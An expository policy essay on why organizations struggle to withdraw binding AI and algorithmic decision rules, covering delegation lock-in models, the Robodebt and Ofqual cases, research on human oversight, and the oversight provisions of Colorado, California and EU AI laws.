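Practice can restore a skill only if the organization still employs someone to practice. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected the principle that a person should always check what AI does. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said at a conference in October 2026. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

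Rojas was talking about IT and security, not decisions such as who gets farm aid. His conditions were that the tools have minimal privileges and that the agency analyze its risks and monitor its networks continuously. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favor of human review. Rojas's remark is one official's opinion about one kind of work and doesn't show that the department has given up human review in general.

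Rojas's account shows how the barrier to restoring human review can arise without any decision to replace people with AI. The cuts came first, and the tools were a way to cope with them. An agency in that position can't restore human review just by changing a policy. It needs money for salaries, permission to hire, and time to train new staff. If it has already spent the savings elsewhere, it also has to take that money back.

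### Blame, dependent procedures and missing records

An organization may have enough skilled staff and still keep a bad arrangement because nobody wants the blame for ending it. Niu made this point about single overrides, and it applies at least as strongly to a whole policy. If the college's model refuses a deserving student, the manager can say that staff followed the approved procedure, but if the manager drops the model and an officer then pays a fraudulent claim, people will blame the manager.

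Researchers don't seem to have measured how often this fear prevents a withdrawal, which probably depends on people's job security. Kentucky's judges could depart from a score by giving a short reason, and they gradually returned to their old habits even though the law still required the score.

Other procedures can also come to depend on a machine's output. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models mathematically how doctors adopt AI, with software that writes up consultations as the main example. A doctor who uses the software only to finish notes faster can stop at any time. But a clinic may use the time saved to schedule more patients, and then its booking system, office staff and patients have to adjust. Ercole assumes people gradually forget the old way of working once enough of the clinic has changed.

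That assumption is plausible, but Ercole builds it into the equations and has no data that test it. The model's main result also suggests that this barrier is often low. Doctors easily get stuck halfway, keeping the personal benefit without changing the schedule. A clinic in that state could drop the software and lose little except time.

Missing records are a less obvious obstacle. The water department, for example, had no record of its officers' independent decisions. After a few years without such records, someone who wants to return to human judgment can't show that it was better, while supporters of the model can point to this month's figures. The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because the clinics had kept records of 795 examinations from before the tool was introduced. Few offices have comparable records of decisions about hardship or fairness, and it is also much harder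 to say which of those decisions were right.

### Why people may keep delegating after quality falls

In Hila (2026), *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, lock-in comes from individual choices. Hila adapts Arthur's model to people who decide how much work to hand over to AI. The value of delegating to one person is:

value = quality of the result ÷ effort + r × number of people who delegate

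Here r is the added benefit of a choice when one more person makes it, for example because colleagues share prompts and expect documents in the same format. Hila assumes that quality may rise at first but falls once many people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them.

Suppose people choose whichever option gives more quality per unit of effort. In an invented example, doing a task oneself gives a quality of 0.95 for an effort of 1.0, while delegating it gives a quality of 0.90 for an effort of 0.3. If we ignore the gain from matching others, human work scores 0.95 ÷ 1.0 = 0.95 and delegation scores 0.90 ÷ 0.3 = 3.0, so people delegate. If the quality of delegated work then drops to 0.60, delegation still scores 0.60 ÷ 0.3 = 2.0, so nobody switches back, even though the results are much worse than what people used to produce themselves. Human work scores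 higher only if delegated quality drops below 0.285.

The other barriers lower that threshold further. If people are out of practice and now need an effort of 1.6 to produce a result of quality 0.80, human work scores only 0.5, and delegation scores higher until its quality drops below 0.15. The threshold also falls when more people delegate than don't, if both groups gain from matching others. Suppose r is 0.01 and 40 people in an office delegate while 10 do not. Delegation then gets an extra 0.40 and human work an extra 0.10, which lowers the threshold from 0.285 to 0.195 even with everyone in full practice.

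No individual can repair the damage, because one person who returns to careful work bears the full effort but barely improves overall quality. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

Much of this result, however, comes from dividing quality by effort. By that formula, a nearly worthless answer, with quality 0.10, scores 3.3 if it takes only 0.03 effort. Few people would choose a medical diagnosis that way. A more natural formula for important decisions subtracts effort from the value of the result. Suppose a perfect result is worth 10 units and doing the work oneself takes 1 unit of effort. Human work then scores 9.5 − 1.0 = 8.5. Delegation scores 9.0 − 0.3 = 8.7 at first, but only 6.0 − 0.3 = 5.7 after quality falls, so people switch back. If a perfect result is worth only 1 unit, human work scores −0.05 and delegation still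 scores 0.3 after the decline, so people keep delegating.

Bad delegation is therefore most likely to last when the person who saves the effort doesn't suffer from the errors. At the college, the officer saves time by deferring to the model, but it is the student who loses a grant when the model is wrong.

Hila offers no data and doesn't think lock-in is inevitable. A minority of people may keep insisting on checking, and errors may become so common that the arrangement breaks down. Hila also expects organizations to impose audits, disclosure rules and penalties that make careless delegation less attractive. But an organization can also require officers to follow the model, and then even an officer who would rather do the work alone can't switch back.

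### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Hila's delegators may know that their results have become worse, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people would not know, because the model keeps confirming what they already believe. The paper uses "lock-in" for beliefs that become dominant and hard to change, not for office procedures.

Suppose a user tells a model that about 10% of hardship claims are fraudulent. The developer trains the model on conversations like this one, and the user later gets the same figure back from the model. The user takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, even though it only repeats evidence they had already counted. The next round of training then includes the user's more confident statements.

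Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model with one AI and many users, who all estimate the same unknown quantity and keep getting new evidence about it. The outcome depends on:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI

A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. If the number of users multiplied by both weights is 1 or less, everyone's belief eventually approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the loop amplifies itself and the group becomes confident of a false answer. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 on both sides give exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side would cross the threshold.

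This makes lock-in look very easy, but the weights may change as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. They also accept that fact-checking, and what an AI learns from sources other than people, would pull beliefs back toward the truth.

In one simulation, researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, they consulted an authority, also GPT-4.1-Nano, which had read and summarized all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied and ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that this feedback loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. It is weak evidence about people, because the simulated people and the authority were copies of the same model, and the researchers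 had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority.

The researchers also analyzed WildChat, a collection of real conversations that about 167,000 users had with ChatGPT over a year. The main analysis looked only at ideas about morality, politics or religion. The variety of these ideas declined over the year among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but increased among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three version changes the researchers could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after a version change, but only two were statistically significant.

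Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data show what people typed, which may have changed because they were using ChatGPT for different tasks. A year is also too short to show that any belief has become permanent.

The hypothesis applies to an organization only if its model learns from the staff's decisions, because otherwise the model cannot repeat their views back to them. This could happen if the office gave the model its own past decisions as examples to follow. In the water department, those decisions would include the 60 a year that officers accepted only to avoid a long form. The model would then recommend more of the same, and a new officer might take its consistency as a sign that the recommendations were right. Nobody has checked in a real office whether the hypothesis's assumptions hold, and the same is true of Oberman's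 model of an adviser that gains from reliance.

### Two systems that governments withdrew

Governments can abandon binding machine advice, as they did in England and Australia, though neither case involved a language model.

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then set grades with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. A strong student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade would probably not get one. In very small classes the teachers' grades stood, which helped private schools.

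Students received their results on August 13, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the algorithm's grades and let each student keep the teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher. But the share of A and A* grades then rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, and universities had more qualified applicants than places.

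Australia's Robodebt system, which looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, began as a pilot in 2015 and lasted more than four years. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the system often divided the annual figure by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, this calculation would assign them an income of A$1,000 in every period, including those without work, and produce a debt they did not owe.

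Before Robodebt, staff checked such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt required recipients to prove the calculation wrong, often with years-old payslips. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had once handled in a year.

The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, and from 2017 a tribunal ruled against the government in individual cases. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but officials did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish those decisions. As with the Azande oracle, people could overturn a particular answer without threatening the practice. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court.

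Before the Australian government ended Robodebt, its automated debt-recovery system, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. It later refunded what it had collected, but ending the system did not undo all the harm. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The barriers help explain why one system lasted four days and the other more than four years. In England, teachers had already recorded their own judgments, so the government could switch to them at once. Teachers were still doing their ordinary jobs, and the algorithm had been in use too briefly for anyone to lose skill. In Australia, the fallback was to check pay records by hand. Staff still knew how to do this, but they could handle only a small fraction of the cases. The government had also budgeted for the recovered money, so stopping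 would have left a gap.

The victims also differed in how easily they could recognize the error. Hundreds of thousands of English students got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Ministers soon had more to fear from keeping the algorithm than from dropping it. Robodebt's letters reached people, many of them poor, one at a time, and each recipient could easily believe the mistake was their own.

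Both systems ended in scandals, so they are weak evidence about arrangements that do moderate harm and attract no attention. Some organizations stop using a model much more quietly. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried a polyp-detection tool for three months. Doctors there found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the tool and 41.8% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the unit did not continue with it. The unit had comparison figures, the trial was short, and its doctors had never stopped looking for polyps themselves. Other organizations may abandon models just as quietly, or keep poor ones for years, and nobody has counted how often either happens.

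## When should a model's judgment bind, and how can the rule stay revisable?

An organization should decide early which of a model's judgments ought to be binding, because lost skills, lost staff, fear of blame, dependent procedures and missing records can all make a binding rule hard to undo. Some judgments probably should be binding, since the alternative is to rely on somebody's discretion, which has its own faults.

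### What a binding rule gives people

If the water department has no rule on late fees, a customer who missed a payment because of a funeral gets whatever the officer on duty thinks is fair. Officers may disagree more than their manager realizes. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same risks independently. A typical pair of prices differed by 55% of their average (for example, $9,500 and $16,700). Executives had expected a difference of about 10%.

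A rule makes the outcome depend less on which officer handles the case, and it makes favoritism harder. It also gives people something specific to appeal. A customer whose request is denied under a thirty-day limit can argue that the officer miscounted the days or that the limit is too short, whereas without the limit she could argue only that the officer was unkind.

Binding rules can also improve accuracy, though the evidence concerns scores and other formulas rather than language models. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

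That comparison doesn't show whether people improve on a formula when they can see its answer and override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines such overrides by American bail judges. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it, and seem to have made better use of information it didn't have. A ban on overrides would therefore have improved the average decision, but it would also have stopped the best judges from using what they knew.

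### Forecasts and judgments about what is fair

Researchers could score those bail decisions because a released defendant either comes back to court or doesn't. The water department asks some questions of this kind, such as whether a customer will pay within sixty days. But no later outcome would show whether a neighbor's funeral is "good cause" for paying late. The department could ask whether officers, customers or the city council agree with an answer, but that would only measure agreement, and those groups may disagree with one another.

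Many decisions combine an estimate with a choice about how to act on it. A score might estimate that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court, but somebody must still decide whether 15% justifies jail. Evidence that the estimate is accurate doesn't show whether that cutoff is right. An organization could have good grounds for adopting a model's ranking but none for adopting its cutoff, as Guo's comparison of two Claude versions suggests.

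Rules about norms can still bind. A speed limit of 30 is useful even though no experiment could show that 30 is fairer than 28, because drivers can read it and a council can change it. A model may well suggest a sensible limit for late fees, but the limit's authority then comes from the people who adopted it, who can defend or repeal it.

A standing order to follow whatever the model recommends about fairness is much harder to justify. Staff can't check the recommendations against outcomes, and customers have no fixed text to read. Decisions may be more consistent under the order than if ten officers made them, but perhaps only until the developer replaces the model.

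It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible. In a case like the UnitedHealth dispute, a patient who wants to object needs to know whether to challenge the physician's judgment or the score.

Another objection is that a rule repeats its mistakes. Suppose 20 of the water department's 400 requests a year come from people mourning someone who wasn't a relative, and all 20 deserve a waiver. If each of the ten officers handles two of these requests and seven officers would grant them, 6 customers are wrongly refused. If the rule covers only relatives, all 20 are. But 20 identical refusals are easier to notice than 6 scattered ones, and the office can fix them by changing one line. This helps only if someone is looking, and Robodebt repeated one faulty calculation for more than four years.

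### Human review as a remedy

Lawmakers usually answer these objections by requiring a person to review what the machine recommends. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that this remedy often makes things worse. The evidence suggested that people can't do what the policies ask of them, because they tend to miss the machine's errors and often override it when it is right. The policies still make the tools look safe, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool on the ground that a human has the last word. When the tool does harm, the agency and its vendor can blame that human.

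Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Some later experiments support the first part of the argument. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system about as often as one designed to be fair. In Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment, a model's biased recommendations also changed people's choices.

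*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a counterexample from a child-abuse hotline whose staff saw a risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and had done the job before the score existed. Most participants in experiments have neither advantage, and an officer who joined after the model arrived may never have done the job without it.

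Human review can work, but a policy that requires it gives little assurance that it does. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and argues that institutions should treat them as democracies treat officials, with duties to give reasons, collective decisions and mandates that expire. This answers Green's worry about incompetent or badly motivated reviewers better than the worry about legitimacy, since an elaborate system of review could make a bad tool look even more respectable.

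### What three laws require

Colorado, California and the European Union all rely on human review, but at different points in a decision.

| | Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act | California's SB 947 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Hiring, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services | Discipline and firing | Listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits |
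| Human's task | Review a decision again if the affected person asks and review is commercially reasonable | Corroborate an output before an employer that primarily relies on it can act | Oversee the system, with the power to disregard or reverse its output |
| Start | January 1, 2027 (enforcement on hold) | July 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

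Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes their central presumption. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but the presumption still applies because the manager also looks at each candidate's AI score.

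The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager independently analyzed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. The presumption settles only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated.

An employer can also help rebut the presumption by showing that it has departed from the tool's output. This gives employers a reason to record overrides, whereas the water department's long form gave officers a reason to avoid them. It could also encourage a few token overrides. Managers who carefully check a good tool and agree with it every time will have to prove in some other way that they checked it.

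Colorado's approach is stricter than California's privacy rules, which are separate from SB 947 and also take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that those rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Colorado's statute has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. Green's argument supports Colorado's approach, because a business has a strong reason to overstate its human review if that review exempts a tool from regulation.

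When a rejected applicant asks for human review in Colorado, the employer has 45 days to complete it, and AI may not assist. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require, whenever feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor is a subordinate of the person who did. The business would have to protect reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management. It would also have to record the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification, whether the reviewer approved the output or overrode it. Requiring reasons in both cases would correct the water department's mistake of demanding them only from officers who disagreed.

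But such a review may be narrow, as one example in the draft shows. A store's tool refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the tool worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the store's threshold. The review ends without anyone asking whether the threshold is fair, and the next customer with the same score will also be refused.

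Businesses objected to a revised draft in October for other reasons. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs and asked for at least a year to prepare. The complaint about costs is reasonable because a small landlord may not have a second person to serve as an independent reviewer. The statute partly allows for this by requiring review only where it is commercially reasonable.

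Employers may get more time anyway. Staney reports that the adopted rules are not yet final and that a court order still has enforcement on hold. xAI had sued over the state's earlier AI law, and National Law Review reports that a federal court granted a stay on April 27, 2026, at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general.

California's governor signed SB 947, which its sponsor calls the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, described it as the first such law in the country. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate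 it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. Each violation can cost the employer $500.

This review comes before the harm, which is better for a worker than an appeal after losing a job. The standard of review is weaker, though, because a reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse's scanner has recorded a worker's breaks wrongly, a reviewer who reads the scanner's log will find that it matches the recommendation to fire her. The statute also accepts evidence that might reveal the error, such as personnel files and witness interviews, but doesn't require it. The reviewer also doesn't have to be independent of the manager who wants to fire the worker. The dismissal notice must still tell the worker that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. If the review was superficial,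 the notice will give it the sort of legitimacy that worried Green.

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the companies that build high-risk systems and the organizations that use them. Under Article 14, a developer must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. That tendency is real, but awareness alone may not change much when overseers are busy. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so there is no record yet of how they work.

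All three laws seem to leave out one of the main ways a model's judgment becomes binding. The Colorado General Assembly's summary defines the regulated technology as using personal data to produce an output that helps decide something about an individual. That would cover a model that recommends refusing one student's emergency grant, but not a model that drafts the grant policy staff then apply to every student. These laws don't require any review of the drafted policy, whatever its effect.

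### Which chats become official records

People can't easily revise a drafted rule if they don't know where it came from. The National Archives is responsible for deciding what US federal agencies must keep, and it issued a memo dated August 21, 2026. Its main principle, quoted in Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), is that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". Whether a prompt or an answer counts as a record depends on how staff created, maintained and used it. Agencies may dispose of records only under an approved schedule, as the National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* confirms.

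The software vendor Qflow interprets the memo to mean that an answer becomes a record when staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business, and that results they never act on are not records. Suppose a transportation official asks a model three times how long trucking companies should keep a document, gets 12, 18 and 24 months, and puts 18 in the draft rule. Under this interpretation, the agency might keep only the 18-month answer, and the official's successor would not see that the model had also recommended 12 and 24 months.

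Keeping everything would have drawbacks too. Agencies would have to store millions of trivial exchanges, and staff might stop asking a model for objections to their own plans if every question were kept permanently. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the whole exchange whenever any part of it enters a rule. Agencies could include this requirement in their own formal AI policies, which the memo recommends they adopt, according to FedScoop.

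### Keeping a rule open to revision

An expiry date keeps a rule from continuing merely out of habit. If the college's order to consult the model lapses after two years, somebody has to argue for keeping it. The college could also make the order lapse whenever the developer replaces the model. Colorado applied the same idea to government agencies in 1976, when it passed the first general state "sunset" law, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Many states copied it, but some later gave it up, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Nobody seems to have tested expiry dates on rules that came from a model. They will probably fail wherever the organization no longer has the staff to work without the model, because renewal will then be the only practical choice.

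If officers record their own judgment before they see the model's answer, a manager can see how often they disagree with the model and can't mistake compliance for agreement. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this measure with an older AI system that helped 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who first wrote down a provisional reading agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Writing an answer first seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That may reduce accuracy on factual predictions, but an independent opinion is worth more on questions of fairness, where nobody can score accuracy. The measure also takes time, since the officer has to work out every case before getting help.

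A version that takes less work is to decide only a sample of cases without the model. The college gets 100 requests a year that its laptop rule doesn't cover, and it could give 20 of them, chosen at random, to an officer who never sees a recommendation. If the officer approves 14 of the 20 while the model approves 40% of the rest, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an officer who shared the model's standard would have less than a 1% chance of approving 14 or more. The college would learn that its practice had become stricter than its staff would be on their own, and the officer would keep up the skill of deciding requests without the model.

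An obvious objection is that 20 students, chosen by lottery, are judged by a different standard. The college could avoid this by letting the model's recommendation decide those cases too, and keeping the officer's judgments only for comparison. It could instead give each student in the sample the more generous of the two decisions, as England eventually did with exam grades. Experiments routinely use this kind of comparison, but no one seems to have published a trial of it as a permanent safeguard in an office.

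Logs of reasons and model versions help people find out what went wrong and which cases it affected. Colorado's law requires employers to keep compliance records for at least three years, and Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that these may include version identifiers and changelogs. With such a log, the college could see that approvals fell in the week the developer changed the model. A usable log requires a service that discloses its exact model version.

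Reasons are harder to log well. Colorado's August draft required reasons specific to the evidence, not a recitation of the tool's general logic. A reviewer could still ask another model to write them, although the rule against AI assistance forbids it. Some experimental evidence supports making people answerable. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of overreliance when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Those students were accountable for results, though, and an office that asks only for a paragraph of reasons may not get the same benefit.

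Finally, somebody needs the power to act on this information. A reviewer under Colorado's or California's law can change the decision in one case, and an overseer under the EU Act can disregard an output or stop the system. Those powers don't include repealing the store's credit threshold or the college's order to consult the model. An organization can give that power to an owner who is named on the rule and receives the overrides, complaints and sample results. The owner should have written permission to suspend the rule without first proving that the alternative is better, since the evidence for that may not exist. This would reduce the fear of blame for ending a rule, but it might make one cautious person responsible for a rule that a committee would have dropped. Researchers don't appear to have tested this arrangement.
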